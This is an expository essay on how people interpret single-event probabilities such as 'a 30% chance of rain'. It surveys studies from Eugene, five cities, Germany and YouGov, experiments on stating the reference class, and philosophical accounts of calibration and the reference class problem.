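# "A 30% chance of rain": single-event probabilities and the unstated reference class

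## Surveys of what people think "a 30% chance of rain" means

A single-event probability is the probability of one event, such as rain in Berlin tomorrow, given without mentioning a wider class of events. Weather forecasters publish such figures every day. Doctors quote them for side effects, expert witnesses for DNA evidence, and people who study artificial intelligence for the chance of a catastrophe or the date of a breakthrough. A percentage is ordinarily a share of some set of cases, called the reference class, and listeners who hear only "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" have to guess what that set is. It might be all the days on which forecasters issue this same forecast. Listeners have also taken it to be the hours of tomorrow, the parts of the region, or a group of meteorologists.

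*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) introduces the problem with a story about a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. Many of them became anxious. He later told patients instead that of every ten people to whom he prescribes the drug, three to five have sexual problems. Patients seemed more at ease with this, and he realized he had never checked how they understood the old wording. Many had thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist's reference class was his patients, so any one of them might have no problems at all. These patients took the reference class to be their own sexual encounters, so they expected to have problems some of the time. The story is an anecdote, with no count of how many patients misread him, but it shows how such a misunderstanding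 can last for years when doctor and patient agree on the number and so have no reason to ask what it refers to.

### The official definition

The US National Weather Service defines the probability of precipitation as the likelihood, in percent, that a measurable amount of rain (or snow, measured as water) falls at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. Its public explainer, *Precipitation Probability*, defines "measurable" as 0.01 inch or more and warns that a 40% probability does not mean rain over 40% of the area or for 40% of the time.

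Its account of how forecasters reach the number is more surprising. They multiply two quantities:

P = C × A

Here C is the forecaster's certainty that precipitation will form in the area or move into it, and A is the share of the area that the forecaster expects it to cover. A forecaster announces 40% when 80% sure of rain that would cover half the area, or when 40% sure of rain that would cover all of it.

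The chance of rain *somewhere* in the area is C, which can be much higher than the published figure. In the first example it is 80%, twice the 40% in the forecast. People who think the percentage refers to area have some reason to. When the forecaster is certain of rain, C is 1 and the percentage is the expected share of the area that will get rain. In other cases it is an average. With C at 80% and A at 50%, there is an 80% chance of rain over half the area and a 20% chance of no rain, which averages out at 40% of the area. It is a mistake to treat that average as a guarantee that 40% of the area will get rain tomorrow.

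Gigerenzer and colleagues take the official figure to mean that when the weather is like today's, at least a minimum amount of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases. They call this the "days" reading and contrast it with the "time" reading (rain for 30% of the time) and the "region" reading (rain in 30% of the region). The time and region readings treat rain as certain and leave only its duration or location in doubt, whereas under the days reading it may not rain at all. They concede in a footnote that meteorologists do not always agree on one definition. They defend the days reading by arguing that people judge a forecaster's accuracy over many days of forecasts, whatever definition the forecaster prefers.

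### Five cities in 2002

Gigerenzer and colleagues expected people to interpret rain probabilities differently, with less confusion where the public had been exposed to them for longer. To test this, they surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities in the autumn of 2002 and paid them for their time. The mass media had reported rain probabilities since 1965 in New York (103 respondents), since 1975 in Amsterdam (117) and since the late 1980s in Berlin (219). In Milan (203), the probabilities appeared only on the internet, and in Athens (108), the mass media did not report them.

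Each person imagined hearing that there was a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and picked the most and least appropriate of three meanings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain "on 30% of the days like tomorrow". The researchers varied the order of the answers for half of the Berlin sample and found that the order made no difference.

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, about a quarter chose time, and a few chose region. In the four European cities, only between a fifth and a third of people chose days. Time was the favourite in all four, though first choices in Athens were spread fairly evenly. People in all four European cities most often picked days as the *least* appropriate meaning, although the researchers counted it as the right one. Hardly anyone ranked it second. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". Gigerenzer and colleagues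 suggest that people want to know where, when and how much it will rain, and so do not naturally think of a collection of other days.

The researchers also asked people to explain the forecast in their own words. Many repeated it ("a 3 in 10 chance of raining tomorrow"). Several people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists believe it will rain. A woman in Berlin said that if you look up and see 100 clouds, 30 of them are black. Some people in Amsterdam thought the percentage referred to the amount of rain. A young woman in Athens, where the media published no such figures, came close to the frequency idea by saying that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them tomorrow. Many others felt they knew what the forecast meant but could not explain it.

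Familiarity with probability forecasts mattered little. Across the five cities, the share of people choosing days did not rise with the number of years such forecasts had been published; only New York fitted the prediction. The researchers also calculated the proportion of each person's life spent with these forecasts, which ranged from 0 for everyone in Athens and Milan to 1 for a New Yorker born after 1965. This proportion correlated with choosing days at r = 0.2, with choosing region at –0.2, and with choosing time not at all. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Even that may overstate the effect of exposure, because the measure also depends on a person's city and age, and New York differed from the other cities in more than its weather reports.

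Respondents also gave the probability of rain at which they would take an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. The average was 55.9% among those who chose days, 53.5% among those who chose time, and 50.6% among those who chose region. The order makes sense, because someone who believes that rain is certain has more reason to carry an umbrella. But the largest gap, between days and region, is only a quarter of a standard deviation, much smaller than the difference in meaning would suggest. Someone who really believed that any forecast above zero guarantees rain somewhere in the region would be unlikely to wait for 50%. When deciding whether to take an umbrella, most people seem to treat the number as a rough index of how likely they are to get wet, whichever interpretation they choose on a questionnaire.

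### The norm that came out of it

Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded from these results that experts should always state the reference class. In their suggested wording, the forecaster gives the 30% figure, says that it does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and explains that "in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction" there is at least a trace of rain the next day.

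The 2002 survey did not test this wording. Every respondent heard the same forecast without an explanation, so the claim that misunderstandings "can be easily reduced" was a prediction. The model wording also changes the reference class. The questionnaire referred to days *like tomorrow* without specifying how they must be alike, while the model wording refers to occasions when meteorologists make this prediction, which anyone with an archive of forecasts could count.

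Gigerenzer and colleagues did have evidence that the public rarely gets an explanation, and sometimes gets a bad one. They looked through newspapers and spoke to weather services in the four European countries. The *Berliner Morgenpost* printed the probability of rain every day on a picture of a dial and never explained it. An Italian meteorologist complained that journalists turn percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". The Dutch weather institute, KNMI, published a table in which 30–70% meant both "possible" and "in some places", so readers could take two meanings from one row. The website of Sirmione, a town on Lake Garda, correctly told readers that a probability of 70% does not mean rain for 70% of the time or in 70% of the region. But it then explained the figure as 7 chances in 10 of rain *somewhere* in the region, which is the quantity C from the formula above, not the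 official probability.

### Earlier and later surveys

The confusion between a point and an area was already the main finding of *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980). In May 1979, the researchers gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students who had answered an advertisement in the campus newspaper. One question offered four meanings for a 30% forecast. Most respondents (56%) chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area, while 39% chose the correct answer, a 30% chance of rain at any one particular point "(for example, at your house)". According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, 3% chose the answer about time and 3% chose the answer about the share of the area.

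Some meteorologists at the time wanted to drop the percentages because the public did not understand them. Murphy and colleagues asked a matching question about a forecast in words, "precipitation is likely today", and only 28% gave the point answer, compared with 39% for the numerical forecast. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gave no support to the idea that words are clearer. On separate questions about the numbers themselves, 65% and 90% answered correctly, and two-thirds of the sample found a forecast with a number more useful than one without. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understand the probability but not which event it refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues replied that the class of events is missing too, and resolving this dispute depends on what a probability is.

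The Eugene answers were not very stable from one question to the next. Of the 22 people who gave the point answer for the forecast in words, 14 also gave it for the 30% forecast. Murphy and colleagues call the answers reasonably consistent, and 14 is more than the eight or nine (39% of 22) one would expect if the two answers were unrelated. But the other eight people chose a different event when a percentage replaced the word "likely", so for at least some people the questionnaire did not measure a settled understanding.

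*Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change* (Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig, 2020) reports on a better sample of 1,004 people in Germany, whom a market research company selected to represent the country. In home interviews in January 2017, they were offered the same three readings as in 2002, except that the right answer now referred to the days on which forecasters issue this forecast, not to "days like tomorrow". Only 23% chose it, fewer than the third or so expected from random guessing, so the right answer seems to have put people off, much as it had in the European cities fifteen years earlier. The most common choice this time was the area reading, with 47%.

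Like Murphy and colleagues, they also asked about forecasts that give no probability. They asked people how many out of ten summer thunderstorm forecasts, made a day ahead, turn out to be false alarms. The public's median guess was four, while the German weather service puts the number at about eight. People know that a thunderstorm may not come when the forecast simply says "there will be a thunderstorm", but they have little idea how often that happens.

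The newest survey on what a rain percentage means is YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2023), a poll of 1,000 American adults in April 2023. YouGov asked what "Precipitation: 80%" means for tomorrow in "your area". Most people, 63%, chose an 80% probability of rain tomorrow in the area. Another 15% chose rain over 80% of the area, 7% chose rain for 80% of the day, 7% chose 80% of the usual amount of rain, and 8% were not sure. YouGov reported that the 63% "got it right", but their answer only repeats the forecast without naming a reference class. "In your area" could mean at your house or anywhere nearby, a distinction most of the Eugene sample got wrong. YouGov repeated the poll with 1,100 adults in December 2025, but the published questions from *Weather Forecasts* (2025) do not include one on the meaning of the percentage.

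One result in the 2023 poll does not fit the exposure hypothesis well. Among people aged 65 and over, 88% chose the answer that YouGov counted as correct, compared with 41% of adults under 30, although the younger group had lived with published rain probabilities all their lives. The older group checks forecasts far more often, with 85% looking at least daily, compared with 33% of the under-30s. Paying attention to forecasts may matter more than growing up in a country that broadcasts them, though a poll of this kind cannot separate the effect of attention from that of age.

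| Survey | Who answered | Answer counted as right | Share choosing it | Most popular other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 1979 | 79 people in Eugene, Oregon | 30% chance at any one point | 39% | Somewhere in the area (56%) |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2002 | 103 people in New York | 30% of days like tomorrow | About two-thirds | Time (about a quarter) |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2002 | 647 people in four European cities | 30% of days like tomorrow | A fifth to a third | Time |
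| Fleischhut and colleagues, 2017 | 1,004 people across Germany | 30% of days with this forecast | 23% | Area (47%) |
| YouGov, 2023 | 1,000 adults across the US | 80% probability of rain in your area | 63% | Area (15%) |

The fourth column can't be read as a trend, because the samples range from students who answered an advertisement to a national quota sample, and the right answer is different in almost every row. The wrong answers people choose also depend on the options offered. Time drew 3% in Eugene and was the most popular answer in Berlin in 2002, yet Germans in 2017 preferred area. "Somewhere in the area" was the most popular answer in the one survey in the table that offered it separately. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that it did well in Eugene partly because it and the other leading answer were longer and more carefully phrased than the rest. Results can vary even when the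 same team asks the same question. In pre-tests with 236 people in four other American towns, Murphy and colleagues found 51% for the point and 43% for "somewhere in the area", the reverse of the order in Eugene.

Some people who choose the area reading in a survey may have formed that opinion on the spot, which is another reason to be cautious about claiming that half the public "believes" in it. When Murphy and colleagues asked people to write down what the forecast meant, before showing them any options, 58% of those who replied restated the number. Only 24% gave a frequency, such as "30 out of 100 days like these, it rains", and 18% used words like "mild chance". A person who restates the number may have a reference class in mind, or may never have thought about it, but has to pick one in a multiple-choice question. The surveys do establish a weaker point that still matters for the norm.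 In every sample, people who heard the same number chose contradictory meanings for it, and no single correction (say, "this is not about time") would have dealt with all of them.

### Disagreement among forecasters

Professionals do better than the public, but some still misinterpret the forecast. Fleischhut and colleagues put their questions to 144 employees of the German weather service who had relevant training and worked on meteorological questions. Of these, 77% chose the days answer and 21% chose area. Robert Mureau of the Dutch institute told Gigerenzer and colleagues in 2002 that when his colleagues ask people, including meteorologists, what the forecasts mean, "the confusion about probabilities is striking".

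Stewart, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Through the Eyes of the Experts*, surveyed 188 American meteorologists and broadcasters and found that they too defined the probability of precipitation in different ways. An earlier conference abstract on the same survey, *Through the Eyes of the Experts* (2014), attributes the differences to working practice. Forecasters derived the figure from computer models in different ways, some split a twelve-hour probability into shorter periods, and some applied a probability for a single point to a whole warning area. They were still highly confident in their own definitions. Of those who answered online, 43% thought the profession used the term with little or no consistency, and 8% thought it used the term consistently. On average they guessed that 22% of the public understood the figure accurately, almost exactly what the German survey found three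 years later. Gigerenzer and colleagues want forecasters to state the reference class, but forecasters who define the term differently would first have to agree on which class to state.

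## Experiments on whether stating the reference class helps

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed in 2005 that forecasts state the reference class along with the percentage. If this works, people who hear both should misread the forecast less often. The psychologists Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota ran the most direct test and found a benefit under only one condition. A few years earlier, a group in Seattle had tried the simpler addition of telling people that it might not rain, without stating the reference class.

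### Telling people that it might not rain

*Probability of Precipitation* (2009) reports three experiments by Susan Joslyn, Limor Nadav-Greenberg and Rebecca Nichols on more than 450 college students in the Pacific Northwest, where it rains often. According to the University of Washington, where Joslyn taught, each student in the first experiment saw one forecast with a low or high chance of rain, next to a cloud icon, a pie chart or a bar graph, and then answered how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", and only 43% chose it both times. Those who answered incorrectly were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket.

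In the second experiment, the students answered in their own words, and about as many were right as in the first. Few explained the percentage itself. Juanchich and Sirota (2018) note in *Not as gloomy as we thought* that only 23 of 169 answers dealt with what exactly was uncertain.

The third experiment gave students either the usual chance of rain, the chance of rain together with the chance of no rain, or the chance of rain with a pie chart under it. Overall, 52% knew that the forecast gave neither a duration nor an area, and students who had read the chance of no rain had significantly lower odds of a mistake. About 64% of that group answered correctly, according to *Not as gloomy as we thought*, but the group had only 33 members, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. It is less clear whether the pie chart helped. The university announced no benefit from it, while a popular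 account of the study, *20 chance of rain 100 chance of innumeracy*, lists both the pie chart and the chance of no rain as helpful.

Adding the chance of no rain to the forecast makes it hard to believe that rain is certain, which is the mistake behind both the time and region readings, but it still leaves out what the 20% is a percentage of. A student could answer "can't tell" to both questions and still have no reference class in mind, or the wrong one. Knowing only that rain is uncertain may be enough for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

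Joslyn later came to think that the mistake has little to do with rain. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call it the deterministic construal error, in which people mistake a statement about how likely something is for one about how much of it there will be. They suggest that one definite outcome is easier to think about than several possible ones, and that people settle on it before they notice an alternative.

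Their own example is a temperature forecast with a bracket marking the range that would contain the actual temperature with 80% probability. A prominent key defined every number, but 36% of participants still read the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the bottom as the night-time low. The researchers tried broken lines, blurred ends and a key inside the picture, but the error rate stayed about the same. When they replaced the picture with the same information in words and numbers, 94% read it correctly. This is mixed evidence for the 2005 proposal to add a sentence of explanation to the forecast. People read plain text well, but many ignored an explanation when they thought they already knew what they were looking at.

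### Naming the reference class in the forecast

Juanchich and Sirota (2016) ran two studies with 1,337 people in the UK and the US, reported in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*. They suspected that both the missing reference class and the percent sign could cause confusion. The percent sign has several everyday uses and might lead people to look for a share of the day or of the region. So they tested forecasts that named the class, and forecasts that replaced the percentage with a verbal expression of probability.

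Naming the class helped only when the forecast also specified the target area. Replacing the percentage with words did not help, which fits what Murphy and colleagues had found in Oregon with "precipitation is likely". Juanchich and Sirota supported these results with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Bayes factors can therefore provide evidence that a change has no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot.

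Stating the reference class seems to have helped only a little. Most people in both countries misinterpreted the forecasts, with about three in ten taking the percentage to mean a share of the time and two in ten a share of the region. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, the two psychologists wrote that all the attempts to fix the problem by rewording forecasts, including their own, had produced "only slight, if any, improvements".

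The condition about the area bears on the dispute between Murphy and colleagues, who thought people misunderstood which event the forecast was about, and Gigerenzer and colleagues, who thought the class was missing. Suppose a forecaster says that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow. Listeners still don't know whether that means rain at their house or anywhere in the county. The location is part of the event definition, the statement of what must happen, where and by when for the forecast to come true. Nobody can count the rainy days in a set without deciding where the rain has to fall. That would explain why naming the class didn't help people who didn't know the area, though other explanations are possible. It also suggests that each side had identified part of the problem.

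### Whether the surveys made the right answer too hard

Juanchich and Sirota then considered whether the surveys' wording was the problem. People might have understood the forecast well enough but rejected "30% of the days like tomorrow" because the phrase is odd. They had reason to suspect the wording because of a 2008 study in which Morss, Demuth and Lazo asked Americans two multiple-choice questions about what a forecast meant, with differently worded options. On the first question, 29% chose the right answer, and on the second, 19% did, but only 7% got both right. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 5.5% would have got both right by chance.

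For *Not as gloomy as we thought*, 92 Americans doing paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated five interpretations of a 30% forecast. The days reading came last for ease of understanding, usefulness and correctness. It was "absolutely incomprehensible" to 34% of them, and 43.5% found it not at all easy to imagine. A new wording did better. It described rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", where an ensemble is a set of computer simulations of the weather. People still found it harder than the time and region readings.

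Juanchich and Sirota conclude that people judge an interpretation correct partly because it is easy to process. The ratings don't establish this, since the same people gave all of them in one sitting, and someone may call an interpretation incomprehensible because they think it is wrong.

In a second study, 114 people from the same website read a plain forecast of a 30% chance of rain in their state and chose between the new wording, the time reading, the region reading and an answer of their own. The new wording drew 59%, region 20% and time 10%. Excluding people who wrote their own answer, 67% chose the new wording, which was the correct answer. In the earlier research, 53% of 339 people from the same website chose the days wording, which was the correct answer there. The difference is statistically significant, but the samples came from separate studies, and people were not randomly assigned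 to one wording or the other. The newer sample was also younger and better educated than the American public.

A more serious doubt comes from a pilot study in the same paper, in which 121 people read each interpretation and picked what a forecaster would most likely have used to calculate the percentage. For the new wording, 60% picked simulations, but 29% picked forecasters, a mistake some people in New York and Berlin had also made in 2002. The second study had no option about forecasters, so anyone who made this mistake would probably have chosen "30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts" and been counted as correct.

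The pilot allows a rough correction. For the old wording, about days, 87% of people picked either days or simulations, both of which are acceptable, but only 65% did for the new wording. If the same proportions held among the people who chose each answer in the larger studies, the share who understood would be about 46% with the old wording (87% of 53%) and 44% with the new one (65% of 67%), so there would be no improvement. This calculation could underestimate how many people understood, because people who choose an answer freely may understand it better than people who have to interpret everything on a list. Even so, the rise from 53% to 67% is only weak evidence that the public understands more than the surveys had found.

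Another question in the second study gives better grounds for optimism because it did not depend on the word "ensemble". Asked which statement was absolutely true, 73% of participants chose the one saying that it was not certain to rain in the state at all. That answer rules out the time and region readings but leaves the reference class open. A further question offered "a 3 in 10 chance" of rain at "one specific place in the state", which is close to the official American definition. Answers to it had almost no relation to answers to the other two. Juanchich and Sirota took this as a sign that the question was measuring something else and left it out of the analysis. The weak relation may also mean that people who know it might not rain are still unsure whether the number applies to a place or to the whole state.

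Everyone in the second study read the same forecast, which did not state a reference class. The study's results are about how to write a questionnaire and do not affect the 2016 finding on stating the class.

### Counts and perceived danger

The wording that Gigerenzer and colleagues recommended names a class and counts cases in it ("3 out of 10 times"). Counts can change how people feel about a risk. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and received 409 back. The clinicians read case summaries of hospitalized patients with mental disorders and judged how likely each was to harm someone within six months of discharge. They saw a much higher risk when the researchers described a patient's dangerousness as a relative frequency rather than a comparable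 probability. Slovic and colleagues attributed this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke.

Both versions in this experiment named the reference class, so the result doesn't show a drawback of naming it. According to Turtl, a software company, one version said that "patients similar to Mr. Jones" had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and the other said that "20 out of 100 patients similar to Mr. Jones" were expected to commit one. Turtl adds that twice as many clinicians refused to discharge the patient after reading the second. The experiment therefore compared a percentage with a count, and a forecaster who wanted to avoid the effect could name the class and keep the percentage. It also doesn't show which group judged the danger correctly, because the two numbers are equal and the count may have alarmed people too much or the percentage too little.

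The effect is not universal. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, surveyed 226 experienced clinical psychologists and found that counts made them more cautious only if they worked in forensic facilities. The format made no real difference in a medical experiment, *Risk communication in clinical trials*, where 29 of 82 people who read about risks as frequencies were willing to join a trial, compared with 26 of 80 who read percentages and 28 of 78 who read verbal descriptions. The Prozac patients in the 2005 paper found a count reassuring, perhaps because they had imagined something worse.

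### What reviewers of the evidence recommend

*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), supported by the US National Weather Service, reviewed 327 studies from weather, health and other fields. It found that people nearly always decide better, or trust a forecast more, when it includes a probability than when it gives only the predicted outcome. A percentage is therefore probably more useful than no percentage, even without a stated reference class.

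They also advise forecasters to state the reference class. In their example, a forecaster who would have said there was "a low chance of tornadoes" in the Oklahoma City area instead says that the chance is 2%, meaning that a tornado comes within 25 miles of the listener on one out of every 50 "days like today". The new wording adds a number, a reference class and a much more exact definition of the event. Given what Juanchich and Sirota found in 2016, stating the 25-mile distance may matter as much as stating that the event happens on 1 in 50 such days.

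Little evidence supports this advice. Ripberger and colleagues cite the 2005 survey, which did not test it, and *Not as gloomy as we thought*, which changed the answer options in a questionnaire rather than the forecast. They mention the 2016 paper only in a list of studies on how good people are with numbers. Their example also uses "days like today", although a third of the people who rated a very similar phrase had called it absolutely incomprehensible. They call turning findings into recommendations the most subjective step of their review, and this recommendation is best read as expert judgment.

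Better support comes from experiments with statistical problems. Ripberger and colleagues report that Neace and colleagues found in 2008 that people make fewer errors with frequencies than with percentages, but that most of this advantage disappears when researchers control for the reference class. Frequencies may help largely because it is hard to say "20 out of 100" without saying what the 100 are. But solving a statistical problem is a different task from understanding a weather forecast, and Ripberger and colleagues recommend percentages for forecasts, saying that frequencies can confuse people.

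Most of the clinicians interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of clinicians’ strategies to communicate risks to patients* favoured frequencies because they believed patients understand them more easily. One neurologist tells patients how many "of 1000 people" get a rare and dangerous side effect. The interviews recorded clinicians' opinions and did not test what patients understood. But a doctor who gives a frequency this way names the reference class without having to think about it, because there are patients to count, whereas a weather forecaster predicting rain for tomorrow has to decide which other days to count with it.

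## What a percentage can refer to when the event happens once

Tomorrow happens only once, so a forecaster who wants to state a reference class has to group it with other days, real or imagined. In a 1971 passage that Gigerenzer and colleagues quote, Allan Murphy, who later led the survey in Eugene, and Robert Winkler argued that the forecast is for one unique situation, "not for a large collection of similar situations". They explained a probability of 3/10 as a bet in which the forecaster is indifferent between receiving $3 for sure and receiving $10 if measurable rain falls.

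On this betting reading, the percentage measures a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who prefers the gamble to the $3 thinks the chance of rain is above 30%, and someone who prefers the $3 thinks it is lower, at least when the sums are too small for the risk to matter. The bet doesn't involve a class of days, but the event must be defined exactly because someone has to decide whether to pay the $10. This explains why Murphy and his colleagues blamed the confusion in Eugene on the event.

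Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that forecasters also need to state the reference class, because people judge them over many days. Rain on one Tuesday can't show whether 30% was a good forecast for that day.

In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2018) sorts theories of probability by whether they treat it as a property of groups or of individual cases, and he applies this distinction to answers from the 2002 survey. He tentatively classes "3 out of 10 meteorologists" and "30 black clouds out of 100" as counts of existing things. Two other people had said that the number is only about whether it rains, not how long, where or how much, and Dawid calls these views "individualist". Their answers are incomplete by the standard of the 2005 paper because they name no reference class, but by Murphy and Winkler's standard they may lack only a statement of where the rain has to fall.

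### A storm that may not arrive

Even for the same class of days, the probability of rain depends on how the event is defined. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a storm reaches a region tomorrow. If it arrives, it wets 75% of the area, and every place is equally likely to be in its path. On 100 such days, the storm arrives on 40 and wets a particular garden on 30 of those. The probability of rain is therefore 30% in the garden and 40% somewhere in the region.

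The percentage can also change with the reference class while the event stays fixed as rain in the garden. If the wind blows from the south on 50 of the 100 days, and 30 of the 40 storms arrive on those days, the garden gets rain on 45% of the days with a south wind, 15% of the other days, and 30% of all 100 days. All three figures are correct, so defining the event exactly does not settle which days to count.

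The example also bears on the region reading. Averaged over the 100 days, the share of the region that gets wet is 75% of 40%, or 30%, the same as the probability for the garden. This holds generally. Put N gauges across the region and let R be 1 for a gauge that gets wet and 0 for one that stays dry. The wet share of the region is then

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

and its expected value is the average of the N gauges' probabilities of getting wet. Schaefer and Livingston (1990), in *Operational Implications of the “Probability of Precipitation”*, pointed this out about the official American forecasts, where the average probability at a point is also the expected coverage.

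But on each of the 100 days, the storm wets either 75% of the region or none of it, never 30%. People who chose the region reading in the surveys may have meant that 30% of the region gets wet on average, which is correct, or that 30% of it will get wet tomorrow, which is usually wrong. It is impossible to tell from the questionnaires which they meant.

The time reading, that it will rain for 30% of the day, can't be defended in the same way. The official definition counts any measurable rain at a given point during the forecast period, whether it falls for one hour or twelve. If a storm would last two hours, a 30% chance of it means an average of 0.6 hours of rain at that point, or 2.5% of a 24-hour day.

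### Which days to count

Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, ask of a 70% forecast, "in 70% of what will it rain?" One of their answers is similar past days. Before computer models, forecasters compared the day's wind and pressure with old records to see what weather had followed. McGill University also gives this days reading in a public explainer. There, 60% means that when these conditions occur in the area, there is some rain 6 times out of 10. People can picture such a class, but no two days are identical, so someone has to decide which similarities count.

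The percentage can also refer to simulations of the next day. A weather service runs its computer model many times and counts the runs in which it rains. Anyone with access to the runs can count them, but Peters and colleagues say that their link to physical reality is "not completely clear". If the model produces rain too often, it might rain on only 20 out of 100 days for which 30 out of 100 runs were wet.

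Simulations differ from imagined repetitions of the real world, such as the "100 lives" of the young woman in Athens. Dawid tentatively calls her answer metaphysical. He finds such repetitions closer to science fiction than to science, because nobody can observe any world but this one. But he thinks they can help people grasp a number, and mentions a website where a person's possible futures appear as red and green symbols.

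A third possible class is all the occasions on which the forecaster says 30%. These can be very different from each other, since a forecaster may say 30% before a thundery afternoon in July and again before a weak front in January. Gigerenzer and colleagues nevertheless switch to this class in their recommended wording as if it were the same as days like today. The frequency of rain can also differ between the two classes. If the forecaster misjudges other kinds of weather, it might rain after 30% of days like today but after only 20% of all the forecasts of 30%. The phrase "in 3 out of 10 times when meteorologists make this prediction" is a claim about the forecasters' record rather than the weather, so a weather service with a poor record would be telling the public something false if it adopted the recommended wording.

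### What a forecaster's record can show

Forecasts are calibrated when events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Dawid points out that the events need not be of the same kind. A person who gives 30% to rain, to an election result and to a late train has put all three in one class. Calibration therefore gives even a credence a reference class, which is all the claims to which that person gives 30%. The class exists even if the person never thought about it or one of its members can happen only once. The same is true for p(doom), the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

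Dawid brought the two sides of the dispute closer together in 1982 by proving that people whose probabilities are consistent with one another must be certain that their own forecasts will turn out calibrated in the long run. Murphy and Winkler's forecaster may mean nothing more than a bet on tomorrow, but still has to expect rain after about 3 in 10 of the 30% forecasts. If it rains much more or much less often than that over a long record, the forecaster has to admit that something is wrong. So a forecaster can mean the number as a bet and still test it against a class of days, and the test gives listeners a reason to care about someone else's betting odds.

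Benedikt Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that the purpose of probabilities is to predict how many events will happen. In his umbrella example, getting wet is a loss of 3 units and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1. Over 100 days with a calibrated forecast of 30%, always carrying the umbrella loses 70 units and never carrying it loses 90, so carrying it is better. The break-even point is a forecast of 25%. Nobody needs to know which 30 days will be wet, because the loss is the same for every wet day.

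Calibration is a much weaker check on any one forecast. Dawid imagines a place where wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 0% or 100% and is always right, yet they give different probabilities for tomorrow. Checking only every second day shows that the first forecaster is miscalibrated on those days, since it rains on all of them or none. Stricter tests select days using information the forecaster had at the time, such as only Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Dawid shows that if two forecasters have the same information and pass every test of this kind, their forecasts must converge as the number of days grows without limit. But either could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass, so even a perfect record does not determine the right probability for one day. No method guarantees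 such a record for every possible sequence of weather.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes two worlds that we could not tell apart from any record of rainfall. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God picked half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Tomorrow's "true" probability of rain is 50% in the first world and either 0% or 100% in the second.

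Known outcomes can help settle disagreements between two models that make many predictions. If the models often disagree, someone can find a large group of cases for which their average predictions differ, and compare both averages with what happened. At least one model must be wrong about the group, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Repeating this brings the models into agreement on almost every case, though the probabilities they agree on may still be wrong. The method can't settle a dispute about a single unprecedented event, because there is no large group of similar cases with known outcomes.

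### One event, many classes

The south wind in the storm example raises the reference class problem, which John Venn discussed in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866 and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named. An event belongs to many classes, and different classes have different frequencies. Dawid's example is a student called Karl who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate the risk that he fails from how often he fails other exams, say 10%, or from how often other students fail statistics, say 40%. Both answers are sensible, but the first ignores how hard the statistics exam is and the second ignores Karl's own record.

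Adding more detail does not solve the problem. Roth and colleagues imagine estimating the probability that a woman called Alice will die within a year. Her age, sex and blood pressure put her in one class, and adding her weight, job and vaccinations puts her in smaller classes with different death rates. If the class is defined by everything known about her, it contains only Alice, so there is no frequency to look up.

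The reference class problem looks worst for people who define probability as frequency. Even Mario Hubert, who tries to revive that view on the basis of physics in *Reviving Frequentism* (2020), leaves some everyday talk of probability to other theories. But Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that rival theories have versions of the same problem. For example, a forecaster who treats probabilities as betting odds still has to decide which past days to learn from.

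That decision concerns the base-rate class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability, which can differ from the class that explains what the number means. Suppose a forecaster finds that it rained after 20% of past days with similar pressure, then sees a storm on the radar and raises the forecast to 30%. The days with similar pressure are the base-rate class. Telling the public that it rains after 30% of those days would be false, but it may well rain after 30% of this forecaster's 30% forecasts. Two forecasters can agree on what "30%" means and still disagree about which past days to use, which is a disagreement about the weather. In the Prozac story from the 2005 paper, the explanation was easy to give because the psychiatrist's patients could serve as both classes.

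Dawid reasons similarly about Cain, a prisoner who is up for parole. Dawid would look at how often people like Cain, and even people unlike him, commit violence after release. He would take these frequencies into account when setting his betting odds on Cain, but they wouldn't determine the odds. Other people could decide how far to trust the odds by checking Dawid's record on other cases.

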